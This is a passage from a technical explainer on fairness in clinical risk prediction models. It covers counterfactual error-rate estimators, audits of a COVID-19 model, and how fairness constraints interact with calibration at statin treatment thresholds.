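|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Men and women | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 15.3 |
| Lupus | Men and women | −0.2 | −3.8 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Black and white | 1.4 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Schizophrenia | Black and white | 1.8 | 12.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Most effects were larger in the flags than in the diagnoses. For instance, the direct effect of race on schizophrenia was 1.8 points in the diagnoses and 12 in the flags, which is worrying because doctors already overdiagnose the disease in Black patients. But a threshold can exaggerate a small difference in risk. If many women have a 1.9% risk and otherwise similar men have a 2.1% risk, a threshold of 2% flags all these men and none of the women. Some of the increase may therefore come from comparing flags with diagnoses.

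The direction of the indirect effects is also unclear. Kashyap and colleagues code sex identically for heart attack and lupus, but they interpret both the positive effect for heart attack and the negative effect for lupus as more flags for people with typically male histories.

They then tried several ways of reducing the effects, and none was best for every disease. For heart attack, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.812. Resampling the data to block unfair routes removed the direct effect and lowered the AUC only to 0.809, but left an indirect effect of 11.1 points. Removing the features that differed most between men and women cut the indirect effect to 2.7 points, but reduced the AUC to 0.695. For diabetes, penalising the effects during training removed both the direct and indirect effects and gave an AUC of 0.689. Resampling gave a higher AUC, 0.743, but left a direct effect of 2 points.

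One result casts doubt on the estimates. When the researchers removed race and sex from the inputs, the estimated direct effect was still more than 5 points for the heart attack model and −8.9 points for lupus. A model's predictions cannot depend directly on a patient's sex if the model does not receive it, so the true direct effect should be zero. The researchers estimated the effects using only part of the clinical history, because simulations had shown large errors with 500 or more features. Effects that act through the omitted features then appear to be direct, which probably explains the result.

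The pipeline evaluates models by their AUC and these effects. As with the Stanford experiment, a hospital could not tell from these measures whether the fairer models were still calibrated in each group.

### Prediction sets that stay the same across groups

A model can also show its uncertainty by predicting a range, such as "three to eight days in hospital", instead of a single value. *Conformal prediction* uses past errors to make such ranges wide enough to contain the true value at least, say, 90% of the time. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) makes the range the same whichever group the person belongs to. For each possible value, the method calculates how poorly it fits the model's prediction in every group, combines the results (for example, by averaging them) and includes the value in the range if it fits well enough.

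On the law school data, a student's ordinary ranges before and after the researchers changed the student's race overlapped only partly. The new ranges were identical for both races. They were about 9% wider than the ordinary ranges and still contained the true grade 90% of the time. The guarantee of identical ranges requires U to be independent of A and exactly recoverable from the record and group. Small differences returned when the researchers added noise to the counterfactuals.

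The paper mentions healthcare as a possible use but does not test the method on patients. In a hospital, the 90% guarantee would apply to all patients together and could hide large differences between groups. If longer waits prolonged the stays of patients in group 1, a predicted range that ignored this effect might contain the true length of stay for 97% of patients in group 0 but only 83% in group 1.

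## Estimating untreated error rates from records, and an audit of a deployed model

An auditor checking a model for counterfactual equalised odds needs the untreated outcome, Y⁰, but does not have to simulate patients in another group. Hospital records contain Y⁰ only for untreated patients, who can stand in for the treated ones only under three assumptions.

### Three assumptions and how they fail in hospitals

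*Consistency* means that the outcome recorded for an untreated patient is that patient's Y⁰. It fails if "untreated" covers several situations. For example, a patient whose record shows no antibiotics may have taken some at home. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, consider such hidden versions of a treatment especially likely in electronic health records, which collect treatment information passively. Consistency also fails if one patient's treatment affects another's outcome, as may happen when a patient takes the last intensive care bed.

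*Positivity* means that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated, so the *propensity score*, π = P(D = 1 | A, X, S), must be below 1. If doctors give antibiotics to everyone with bacteria in the blood, the records contain no untreated patients of this kind whose outcomes could be used to estimate how the treated patients would have fared without antibiotics.

*No unmeasured confounding* means that among patients with the same group, record and flag, treatment is unrelated to the untreated outcome:

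Y⁰ ⊥ D | A, X, S.

Estimating untreated error rates from records fails if a doctor treats a patient because they look grey and confused but does not write that down. Treated patients are then sicker than untreated patients with matching records, so an auditor who relies on the untreated ones will underestimate the risk the treated patients would have faced without treatment, and cannot detect the error from the records.

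The assumption is more plausible if the auditor uses more of the record than the model does. Boyer and colleagues point out that a risk model may need only a few inputs at the bedside, while its evaluation can adjust for hundreds of variables. Mishler and colleagues add that the assumption is also more plausible when the flag largely determines who gets treated, since the auditor always knows the flag.

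### Reweighting the untreated patients

Suppose one group contains 24 patients. Doctors treated most of the flagged patients and few of the others, and every treated patient recovered. For simplicity, assume that nothing except the flag influenced both treatment and outcome.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12 | 12 |
| Treated | 8 | 4 |
| Untreated | 4 | 8 |
| Untreated and deteriorated | 3 | 2 |
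| Propensity score, π | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Weight, 1/(1 − π) | 3 | 1.5 |

Five patients deteriorated and the model missed two of them, so the observed false negative rate is 40%. This is too high because treatment removed many of the model's correct flags from the count. Each untreated flagged patient represents three flagged patients, and each untreated unflagged patient represents 1.5 unflagged patients. With these weights, 3 × 3 = 9 flagged patients and 2 × 1.5 = 3 unflagged patients would have deteriorated without treatment. The counterfactual false negative rate is 3/12, or 25%.

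The general formula, in which both sums run over the patients in group a, is

cFNR(a) = Σ [(1 − S)(1 − D)Y/(1 − π)] ÷ Σ [(1 − D)Y/(1 − π)].

Wastvedt and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer in large samples. Their proof uses each assumption once:

1. The target is the average of (1 − S)Y⁰ in the group, divided by the average of Y⁰.
2. Without unmeasured confounding, patients with the same group, record and flag go untreated with probability 1 − π, whatever their Y⁰. The factor (1 − D)/(1 − π) therefore averages 1 among them, and multiplying by it leaves both averages unchanged. Positivity rules out division by zero.
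3. The factor 1 − D removes all treated patients. For the rest, consistency allows us to replace Y⁰ with the recorded Y.

For the counterfactual false positive rate, S replaces 1 − S and 1 − Y replaces Y.

The weights can make the estimate unstable. An untreated patient with a propensity score of 95% counts as 20 patients, so a single unusual recovery or death can change a small group's error rate considerably.

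### Adding a model of the outcome

The auditor could instead predict each patient's untreated outcome. Let μ₀ be the risk among untreated patients with the same group, record and flag. In the example, μ₀ is 3/4 for flagged patients and 1/4 for the others. This gives 12 × 3/4 = 9 flagged and 12 × 1/4 = 3 unflagged patients who would deteriorate without treatment, and again a rate of 25%.

The *doubly robust* estimator that Mishler and colleagues use combines the two approaches. It starts from the prediction and corrects it with the weighted errors of the untreated patients:

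φ = μ₀ + (1 − D)/(1 − π) × (Y − μ₀)

cFNR(a) = Σ (1 − S)φ ÷ Σ φ.

The estimator still works when one of its two models is wrong. For example, the auditor might forget that the flag influences treatment and give everyone a propensity score of 1/2, or might instead ignore the flag when predicting outcomes and give everyone a risk of 5/12, the overall rate among untreated patients.

| Propensity model | Outcome model | Weighted | Outcome model alone | Doubly robust |
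|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong | Right | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Right | Wrong | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40% | 50% | 23% |

If the outcome model is right, the errors Y − μ₀ average to zero among similar patients, whatever their weights. If only the propensity model is right, the weighted errors correct the outcome model's mistakes. The wrong outcome model predicts that 12 × 5/12 = 5 flagged patients will deteriorate, when the true figure is 9. The errors among the four untreated flagged patients sum to 3 − 4 × 5/12 = 4/3, and multiplying by their weight of 3 gives 4, which makes up the difference. The 23% in the last row is close to the true value only by chance.

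In practice both models will be slightly wrong, but Mishler and colleagues prove that the error this causes depends on the product of the two models' errors. Two models that are each off by about 0.1 therefore contribute an error of only about 0.01. This lets auditors use flexible machine learning methods, whose errors shrink slowly as data is added, provided that they fit the models on one part of the records and calculate the error rates on another. Double robustness does not correct for unmeasured confounding, because both models lack any information that is missing from the record, such as the doctor's impression of the patient.

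The estimator can also produce impossible rates. For an untreated patient with π = 0.9 and μ₀ = 0.3 who stays well, φ is 0.3 + 10 × (0 − 0.3) = −2.7. Suppose a small group contains this patient, three treated patients with the same μ₀, and six treated patients with μ₀ = 0.8, and only the last six are flagged. The values of φ add up to −1.8 for the unflagged patients and 4.8 for the flagged patients, so the estimated false negative rate is −1.8/3.0, or −60%. The weighted estimator cannot fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because its numerator is part of its denominator and neither can be negative. In this group, however, it would be 0/0, because no untreated patient deteriorated.

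Wastvedt and colleagues prefer the weighted estimator, partly because it needs only one model and partly because doctors' reasons for treating are often better understood than the biology behind outcomes. They also provide doubly robust versions whose estimates stay between 0 and 1. However, the weighted estimator relies entirely on the propensity model. When they deliberately used a wrong one in a simulation, the groups' estimated error rates were biased.

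### Estimating calibration to the untreated outcome

The same φ can show whether a score is calibrated to Y⁰. Coston and colleagues take all patients with scores in a narrow range, from r₁ to r₂, and average their values of φ. For calibration within groups, we restrict the average to group a:

estimated untreated risk = Σ φ ÷ n,

where the sum covers the n patients in group a with r₁ ≤ R ≤ r₂. The score is calibrated in that range if the result is close to the middle of the range. An approximate 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(variance of φ ÷ n).

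Treatment makes this interval wider. Suppose 400 patients in a group have scores close to 20% and all have an untreated risk of 20%. If none were treated, the interval would extend about 4 percentage points either way. If doctors treated three quarters at random, it would extend about 8 points, as though the group contained only the 100 untreated patients. A score that underestimated the group's risk by 5 points could then pass the check.

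Checking calibration only among untreated patients can miss miscalibration. When Coston and colleagues checked their two child welfare models using only the calls that staff had not investigated, the models appeared similarly calibrated. Only the doubly robust estimates, which cover all calls, showed the underestimation of risk described earlier. The families whom staff chose to investigate differed from the others, so the uninvestigated families could not represent them without weights.

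Boyer and colleagues developed similar estimators for a model's average squared error and applied their methods to predicting patients' cardiovascular risk if they did not take statins. The estimators are valid even if the risk model being evaluated is poor. Boyer and colleagues also cover the calibration curve but leave its doubly robust version to future work.

Calibration may be the measure most sensitive to violated causal assumptions. In simulations, the method in *Prediction under interventions* (2023) correctly identified both a well-calibrated model and one that overestimated risk. Deliberately violating the causal assumptions only modestly biased estimates of how well the model ranked patients. In some scenarios, the bias was larger for the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, a basic measure of calibration.

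### Altering an existing flag

Once a hospital has estimated the counterfactual error rates, it may want to equalise them. Many hospitals buy their risk models and cannot retrain them, so Mishler and colleagues developed a method that needs only the model's flag and the patient's group. It adapts a method that Moritz Hardt and colleagues developed for observed outcomes.

The method switches some flags at random. It uses four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original flag. Let θ(a, s) be the probability that a patient in group a with original flag s gets a flag in the new system. Setting θ(a, 0) = 0 and θ(a, 1) = 1 in both groups leaves every flag as it was. Otherwise, the new error rates are

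new cFPR(a) = θ(a, 0) × [1 − cFPR(a)] + θ(a, 1) × cFPR(a)

new cFNR(a) = [1 − θ(a, 0)] × cFNR(a) + [1 − θ(a, 1)] × [1 − cFNR(a)].

The hospital chooses the largest gap it will accept in each rate and how much weight to give a missed case relative to a false alarm. The method finds the four probabilities that minimise the weighted share of errors while keeping both gaps within their limits. The error rates are linear functions of the four probabilities, so this is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve quickly.

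Mishler and colleagues tested the method on the COMPAS reoffending scores of 5,278 defendants in Florida. They defined the treatment as spending more than three days in jail after arrest, and Y⁰ as whether the person would have reoffended within two years if released. They counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a flag, weighted both kinds of error equally and set the largest acceptable gap at 0.05.

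| | Original flag | Altered flag |
|---|---|---|
| cFPR, African-American defendants | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| cFPR, Caucasian defendants | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gap in cFPR | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| cFNR, African-American defendants | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| cFNR, Caucasian defendants | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Gap in cFNR | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Share of all defendants misclassified (loss) | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The paper's own table labels the two gaps the other way round, but its error rates match the labels used here.

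The altered system removed 9% of African-American defendants' flags and gave flags to 23% of the Caucasian defendants who had none. Overall, it changed 9% of flags. The false positive rates became similar mainly because the rate for Caucasian defendants rose from 24% to 42%. The limits also hold only for the estimated gaps. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap in false negative rates runs from −0.12 to 0.02, so the true gap could be more than twice the limit. Mishler and colleagues present the test as an illustration and draw no strong conclusions about COMPAS, because they could adjust for judges' decisions using only sex, age, number of earlier crimes and seriousness of the charge.

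On the ward of 1,000 patients from the first section, 240 patients had a flag and 60 of them deteriorated. Applying the same probabilities there would remove 9% of the flags at random, taking them from about 22 patients, 5 of whom deteriorate. It would also add flags to 23% of the other 760 patients, creating about 175 new alerts but catching only 9 more of the patients who deteriorate. The random selection depends only on the original flag, so a patient with a risk of 30% is as likely to lose a flag as one with a risk of 20%. Two identical patients could get different flags, and doctors could give no medical reason for the difference. A hospital that has the underlying score could instead use a different threshold for each group, which would change flags only for patients near the cut-off. But one threshold per group can usually equalise only one of the two error rates.

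The method also runs into difficulty when one kind of error is worse than the other. Mishler and colleagues also applied it to the child welfare data, with a maximum gap of 0.01. When they weighted missed cases more than twice as heavily as false alarms, the method flagged nearly everyone. When they weighted false alarms more than one and a half times as heavily as missed cases, it flagged nearly no one. Both results satisfy counterfactual equalised odds but are useless. The exact weights at which this happens depend on the data, but in medicine a missed case is often several times as harmful as a false alarm. Mishler and colleagues suggest that developers who can build a new model should include the fairness limits in its training rather than use this method.

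### The audit of a COVID-19 model

Wastvedt and colleagues applied the weighted estimator to a model that a large health system in the American Midwest used during the pandemic. The health system had trained the model on data from 1,469 adults to predict which hospital patients with COVID-19 would need intensive care or a ventilator, or would die. Doctors used the scores to help decide whom to transfer to special COVID-19 hospitals, called cohort hospitals.

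The audit covered 3,519 patients who tested positive between October 2020 and December 2021. The outcome was death or readmission within 30 days. The treatment was transfer to a cohort hospital, so Y⁰ was the outcome a patient would have had without a transfer. Patients with a model score of at least 15%, about a fifth of the total, counted as flagged. The researchers divided the patients into six groups by age (54 and under, or 55 and over) and race (white, Black, or other). They estimated propensity scores from existing illnesses, medications, earlier emergency visits, laboratory results and vital signs, and excluded 19 patients with propensity scores above 0.7.

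For each error rate, the researchers calculated the gap between every pair of the six groups, then took the average, maximum and variance of the 15 gaps. Even a fair model would show some gaps in small groups by chance, so they repeatedly shuffled the patients' group labels and recalculated the three measures. The *u-value* is the share of shuffles in which the real measure exceeds the shuffled one by more than a chosen threshold, here 0.1. If the real average gap were 25 percentage points and 950 of 1,000 shuffles gave an average below 15, the u-value would be 0.95.

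The test assumes that the model is unfair unless the data show otherwise, so a low u-value is evidence that unfairness is within the threshold. Most statistical tests start by assuming that a model is fair, which means a small study can easily make an unfair model look acceptable.

The average and maximum gaps both had large u-values, which indicates unfairness beyond the threshold. The variance passed the test, but even a very unfair model could pass, because gaps between 0 and 1 have a variance above 0.1 only if their standard deviation is above 0.32.

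Most of the unfairness came from differences between older and younger patients. Error rates also differed by race within each age group, but by less. If older patients are at higher risk, a single threshold could produce this age gap even when the scores are calibrated in every group. The audit did not measure calibration, so it cannot show whether the model's risk estimates were inaccurate.

The audit also assessed the model against an outcome it was not designed to predict. A flagged patient who survived a spell on a ventilator and did not return to hospital counts as a false positive, although the model correctly predicted severe disease. The audit's assumptions are also questionable, because transfers probably depended partly on free beds and on doctors' impressions. Doctors' impressions were almost certainly related to patients' outcomes, and free beds would matter only if they were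 too.

The researchers could not calculate a confidence interval for the false negative rate among younger Black patients. They obtained intervals by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the data, and this group had too few relevant patients for the samples to vary. Several other intervals were very wide, including those for younger patients in the "other" category, which combined Asian, American Indian and other patients whose experiences of the model may have differed greatly.

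### Groups too small to audit

The weighted estimator needs untreated patients in the group who deteriorated without having had a flag. In a group of 50 patients there may be none. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, start instead from the error rate for all patients and adjust it for each group:

cFNR(a) = cFNR × P(A = a | Y⁰ = 1, S = 0) ÷ P(A = a | Y⁰ = 1).

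Suppose the model misses 30% of all patients who would deteriorate without treatment. If a group makes up 2% of the patients who would deteriorate but 3% of those the model misses, the group's false negative rate is 30% × 3/2 = 45%. This formula is equivalent to the original definition, but the auditor can estimate much of it using patients from every group.

To do this, Wastvedt and colleagues add a fourth assumption, that among patients with the same record, group membership provides no further information about the untreated outcome. The auditor can then use all patients to estimate how the record relates to risk, and apply the result to the small group. A second step estimates how likely a patient with a given record is to belong to each group. It uses records of other patients, which need not include risk scores or outcomes, and gives them less weight the more they differ from the main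 data.

The new estimator worked in simulated datasets of 100 to 2,000 patients. The old one sometimes produced no estimate, particularly for minority groups. The researchers then audited the COVID-19 model again, using data from 3,649 patients in five racial and ethnic groups and outside records for 8,449 patients.

| Group | Share of patients | Result for the counterfactual false negative rate |
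|---|---|---|
| White | 74.1% | Slightly more precise |
| Black or African American | 13.9% | Much more precise |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6.3% | Estimate very different from the old method's |
| Asian | 4.2% | Estimate very different from the old method's |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.5% | Interval from 0 to 1 |

The improvement for Black patients is useful because the model had missed only 11 of those with a recorded bad outcome. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the old method gave an implausible rate of 100% with no interval, and the new one gave an interval that covers every possible rate. The outside records contributed almost nothing to any of these results because the method gave them a weight of 0.4%.

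The fourth assumption is a serious limitation for an audit of fairness. If members of a group are sicker than their records suggest, perhaps because doctors have tested them less, then group membership provides information about risk beyond what is in the records. The assumption rules this out, so the method could overlook a model that fails the group for that reason. In the researchers' simulations, the estimates held up well when the assumption was false, but an auditor cannot tell whether a real hospital resembles those simulations.

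### When doctors act on unrecorded information

Auditors who doubt that the record contains every confounder can report a range for the error rate instead of a single figure. To obtain such a range, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, assume a limit on how much risk can differ between people with known outcomes and people with the same record but unknown outcomes.

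In the example of 24 patients, suppose the treated patients' risk of deteriorating without treatment differs by up to 25 percentage points from that of untreated patients with the same flag status. Then between 4 and 8 of the 8 flagged treated patients, and between 0 and 2 of the 4 unflagged treated patients, would have deteriorated without treatment. Adding the untreated patients gives 7 to 11 flagged and 2 to 4 unflagged patients who would deteriorate. The counterfactual false negative rate could therefore be anything from 2/13 (15%) to 4/11 (36%), instead of exactly 25%.

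Rambachan and colleagues tested their method on loan applications to an Australian bank. The bank knows who repaid only among the applicants it lent to. An analysis that ignored confounding suggested that the bank's credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated a "breakdown" level, the amount of confounding at which this difference could disappear. A hospital could do the same for a gap in accuracy between two groups of patients, then ask its doctors whether treated patients could have been that much sicker than their records suggested.

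*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) uses records from before a treatment existed, when every outcome was an untreated outcome. It audits doctors' decisions rather than a model's flags by estimating P(D = 1 | Y⁰ = 1, A = a), the share of patients in group a who receive the treatment among those who would die without it. If 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50, at most 10 of the treated patients did not need treatment. Between 40 and 50 of the 90 were therefore treated, a share of 44% to 56%, however the doctors chose.

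They applied this to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, using a database of American patients from 76 centres. Deaths were so rare that the range was uninformative without a further assumption. They therefore assumed a limit on confounding, γ. Among patients with the same record, those who would die untreated could be between 1/γ and γ times as likely to receive the drug as those who would survive untreated.

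Black patients who would have died untreated received Paxlovid less often than comparable white patients for every γ up to 1.11, and less often than comparable Asian patients for every γ up to 1.21. Having diabetes changed a patient's chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09, so Byun and colleagues conclude that only an unrecorded factor with more influence than diabetes could explain the disparity.

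For white patients, the margin between 1.11 and 1.09 is narrow, and diabetes is only one of many things that doctors consider. But the limits describe a worst case. The gap would disappear at γ = 1.11 only if doctors had favoured those at highest risk among Black patients and those at lowest risk among white patients, which seems unlikely. The analysis also assumes that patients with the same record had the same untreated risk before and after the drug arrived, but new variants or vaccination could have changed that risk.

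### FairLogue: treatment or group?

*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) presents a three-part software toolkit for auditors. The first part calculates ordinary fairness measures for combined groups, such as Black women. The second translates the audit method of Wastvedt and colleagues from R into Python, and the third extends that method to models with no treatment variable.

Souligne and Subbian confuse the two meanings of "counterfactual" when they describe the second component. They say that it examines how predictions would differ if patients were randomly assigned other identities while their treatment and record stayed the same, which is a change of group. But the error rates they define, cFPR(a) and cFNR(a), are based on a change of treatment. Wastvedt and colleagues explicitly chose these rates over counterfactuals about race or sex. The confusion probably comes from the u-value,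 for which the software shuffles group labels. Shuffling shows how large the gaps would be by chance, not what would have happened to anyone in another group.

Souligne and Subbian's printed formula for the false positive rate also omits the propensity weights, so it gives the rate among untreated patients only. In the example of 24 patients, the same omission would change the false negative rate from 25% to 40%. Anyone using the toolkit should check that the code includes the weights.

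The third component does imagine a change in group membership, but it keeps the rest of the record fixed, so it does not test counterfactual fairness. Souligne and Subbian advise reading its results as a diagnosis of the model, not as causal effects.

Their case study used only the first and third components. It examined a model that predicts whether patients will have surgery within six months of a glaucoma diagnosis, based on 3,880 participants in an American research programme. The model identified 78% of the white women who had surgery but 45% of the white men who did. The largest gap in this rate was 33 percentage points between groups defined by both race and sex, compared with 8 points for race alone and 17 for sex alone.

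The third component nevertheless gave u-values close to zero at a threshold of 0.1, which would normally suggest that the model is fair. Souligne and Subbian warn that u-values also approach zero when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, whatever the model does. The component calculates its error rates from modelled probabilities of surgery, so it may hide gaps in patients' actual outcomes. The outcome, surgery, is also a treatment. If doctors operated less often on one group than on another with the same need, the records would show the untreated patients as not having the outcome, and a model that gave them low scores would appear correct.

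## Clinical comparisons of fairness constraints with calibration

Neither the audit of the COVID-19 model nor the 2019 Stanford experiment showed how well the scores were calibrated in each group. Other researchers have trained clinical models to meet group fairness criteria and then checked their calibration. They evaluated the models against observed outcomes and did not set out to test counterfactual criteria, so their results are only indirect evidence about those criteria.

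The inference is strongest for counterfactual fairness, which implies demographic parity when U is independent of A. In that case, the best counterfactually fair model cannot be more accurate than the best model with demographic parity, so a hospital must give up at least as much accuracy for counterfactual fairness as for demographic parity.

Counterfactual equalised odds conflicts with calibration just as ordinary equalised odds does, but the size of the conflict depends on how common the outcome would be in each group without treatment. Results for observed outcomes are a good guide to this conflict only if treatment changed few of those outcomes. They are a weak guide to individual equalised counterfactual odds, which allows a patient's score to depend on their group whenever the outcome also depends on it.

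### Twenty-five comparisons on medical records

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained neural networks on three American databases. These covered 198,644 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals, about 8.1 million hospital patients in a database of insurance claims, and 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston. Depending on the database, the models predicted death, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. The sensitive attributes were race or ethnicity, sex and age. The databases, outcomes and attributes gave 25 combinations.

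For each combination, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss, as in the 2019 experiment. This time the penalty applied to differences between groups of real patients, so they did not need to simulate anyone in another group. They penalised violations of three criteria: demographic parity, equalised odds and *equal opportunity*, the half of equalised odds that concerns patients who have the outcome. For each criterion, one version of the penalty compared the groups' average scores and another compared their whole score distributions. They tried ten strengths of each penalty.

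Without a penalty, the models ranked patients much better in some groups than in others, but their calibration was fairly even. For readmission at Stanford, the AUC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. The average predicted risk was within 0.8 percentage points of the readmission rate in every group. This error is small in absolute terms but larger relative to the readmission rate, which was low. For Black patients, the model overestimated a rate of 5.8% by about 0.7 points, or roughly an eighth.

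The penalties for equalised odds and equal opportunity nearly always made predictions less accurate within every group, and stronger penalties reduced accuracy more. Much of the gain in equality therefore came with worse predictions for patients in all groups. The demographic parity penalty had more varied effects. It sometimes reduced accuracy by a similar amount and sometimes made little difference, and at one setting it raised the AUC for readmission among Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. A penalty could also increase the violation it was meant to reduce. Under the strongest penalty for unequal opportunity between men and women in predicting readmission, the measured violation rose from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

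Pfohl and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. *Absolute* calibration compares a group's scores with its actual risks. *Relative* calibration requires only that the same score correspond to the same risk in every group.

Absolute calibration generally worsened as the penalties for equalised odds and equal opportunity grew stronger, while the demographic parity penalty often had little effect on it. Relative calibration worsened in some combinations and not in others, with no clear connection to the changes in absolute calibration. In the Stanford mortality models, with patients grouped by age, all the penalties affected relative calibration to a similar degree, and the errors were concentrated in a few groups. The impossibility proofs give a reason to expect a conflict with calibration here, because the death rate was 0.6% among patients aged 30 to 44 and 4.0% among those aged 75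 to 89.

These experiments may overstate the trade-offs because, as Pfohl and colleagues note, methods that impose fairness as a strict constraint rather than a penalty might achieve it with less damage. They are also sceptical about counterfactual fairness, although Pfohl and Shah had helped propose individual equalised counterfactual odds a year earlier. They describe the assumption that one can manipulate a sensitive attribute within a well-defined causal model as "particularly unrealistic" for complex data with many variables.

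### How miscalibration moves a treatment threshold

Suppose a woman has a 9% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and her doctor follows a guideline that recommends considering statins when the risk is 7.5% or higher. The risk model underestimates risk by a third for everyone in her group, so it gives her a score of 6% and her doctor does not suggest a statin.

The guideline has not changed, but in this woman's group a score of 7.5% now corresponds to an actual risk of 11.25%. Members of her group must therefore be at considerably higher risk than other patients to get the same treatment. A hospital unaware of the error would believe it was applying the same risk threshold to everybody. If it knew, it could correct the scores or, equivalently, lower the threshold for this group to 5%.

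Overestimation lowers the actual risk at which doctors would suggest treatment. If a score of 7.5% corresponded to an actual risk of 4%, doctors would suggest statins to people for whom the side effects and inconvenience may outweigh the benefit.

### Recalibration or equalised odds at the statin thresholds

One experiment compared two ways of adjusting a cardiovascular model at the thresholds then in use, 7.5% and 20%. The researchers used data on 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six American cohort studies, none of whom had cardiovascular disease or took statins at the start. They divided the participants into four groups by sex and by whether they were Black.

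They trained an ordinary logistic regression, then recalibrated it by fitting a separate curve for each group to convert the model's scores into observed risks. They also trained models with a penalty for differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates at the two thresholds. The table gives the actual risk at each threshold, converted from their overall calibration errors.

| Model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% |
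|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Equalised odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

The equalised odds model made error rates more alike. At the 7.5% threshold, the standard deviation of the four groups' false positive rates fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. But the model also compressed the scores towards the middle of the range. A doctor who followed the guideline would have considered statins for people with a risk of about 4%, rather than 7.5%, and would have treated people as high-risk only when their risk was above 40%, rather than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the 40% figure is wide (33% to 54%), but all of it is well above 20%.

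The model's AUC barely changed, at 0.822 compared with 0.827 for the ordinary model. Judged by AUC alone, the constraint would seem to have almost no effect on performance. The same could be true of the 2019 Stanford models for long stays, whose AUC hardly fell as the fairness penalty increased.

Recalibration had drawbacks too. It raised the standard deviation of the false negative rates at the 7.5% threshold from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points, as expected when groups have different base rates. At the 20% threshold, it improved calibration overall but made it worse for some groups. For Black men with a score of 20%, the actual risk was about 17% before recalibration and 27% afterwards. The worse calibration probably reflects a shortage of data, since the researchers had only 2,562 people to fit the four curves to, few of them at high risk.

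A check of overall calibration can miss such errors. The researchers also tested a revised version of the *pooled cohort equations*, the risk model that accompanied the guidelines. Across the whole sample, a score of 7.5% corresponded almost exactly to a risk of 7.5%. But the calibration error at that threshold had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the four groups, compared with 0.4 for the new ordinary model.

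### New thresholds and an equation without race

The thresholds in that experiment are out of date because the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline in March 2026. Doctors now estimate risk with the PREVENT equations, which give estimates about 40% to 50% lower than those from the pooled cohort equations, according to a summary in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026). Borderline risk now starts at 3%, intermediate risk at 5% and high risk at 10%.

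A patient whose risk was 9% by the old equations would therefore get a score of about 5% from the new ones. If the guideline had kept the 7.5% threshold, this patient would no longer have reached it, even though their health had not changed. Trial evidence also suggested that statins do more good than harm at risks of 3% or more, so the lower scores were not the only reason for lowering the thresholds.

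Unlike the pooled cohort equations, PREVENT does not use race as an input. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested PREVENT on 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California. For each group, they divided patients into ten bands of predicted risk and fitted a line relating predicted to observed risk. A slope of 1 indicates good calibration, a higher slope means the equations underestimate risk, and a lower slope means they overestimate it.

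| Group | Slope for heart attack and stroke | Approximate actual risk at a score of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.21 | 6.1% |
| White | 1.08 | 5.4% |
| Hispanic | 1.03 | 5.2% |
| Asian | 0.86 | 4.3% |

The last column assumes that each line passes through zero. On that assumption, a Black patient who just reaches the intermediate band has about a 40% higher risk than an Asian patient with the same score. Slopes also differed within the broad groups. The slope was 1.01 for patients of Indian origin but 0.71 for Filipino patients, whose risk the equations overestimate considerably.

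Yan and colleagues found that PREVENT performed better than the pooled cohort equations overall and in each racial and ethnic group, so these results do not mean that removing race was a mistake. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing race because the new equations also use kidney function and more recent data. Differences in treatment may also explain part of the variation, since the study used observed outcomes and some patients would have started statins during follow-up. The study does show that even when an equation ignores race, the same predicted risk can correspond to different observed risks in different racial groups.

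### Net benefit

Calibration and error rates do not directly measure how much good a model does. *Net benefit* combines correct flags and false alarms into a single figure, using the treatment threshold, t, to weigh one against the other:

net benefit = P(S = 1, Y = 1) − P(S = 1, Y = 0) × t/(1 − t).

A doctor who is willing to treat at a risk of 15% accepts 85 unnecessary treatments for every 15 necessary ones. One false alarm therefore costs 15/85, or about 0.18, of what a correct flag is worth. On the ward of 1,000 patients from the first section, the model correctly flagged 60 patients and raised 180 false alarms. Its net benefit was

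0.060 − 0.180 × 0.176 = 0.028,

which is equivalent to 28 correct flags per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Flagging nobody would give a net benefit of zero, and flagging everybody would give −0.059.

If the ward kept the same weights but flagged only patients with a score of 30%, the net benefit would fall to 0.021. If it also flagged those with a score of 10%, the net benefit would be 0.026. Because the model is calibrated, the 15% threshold flags exactly those patients whose risk is high enough to justify treatment, which makes it the best threshold. It is also the best threshold in every group for which the model is calibrated, if treatment has the same benefits and harms in each.

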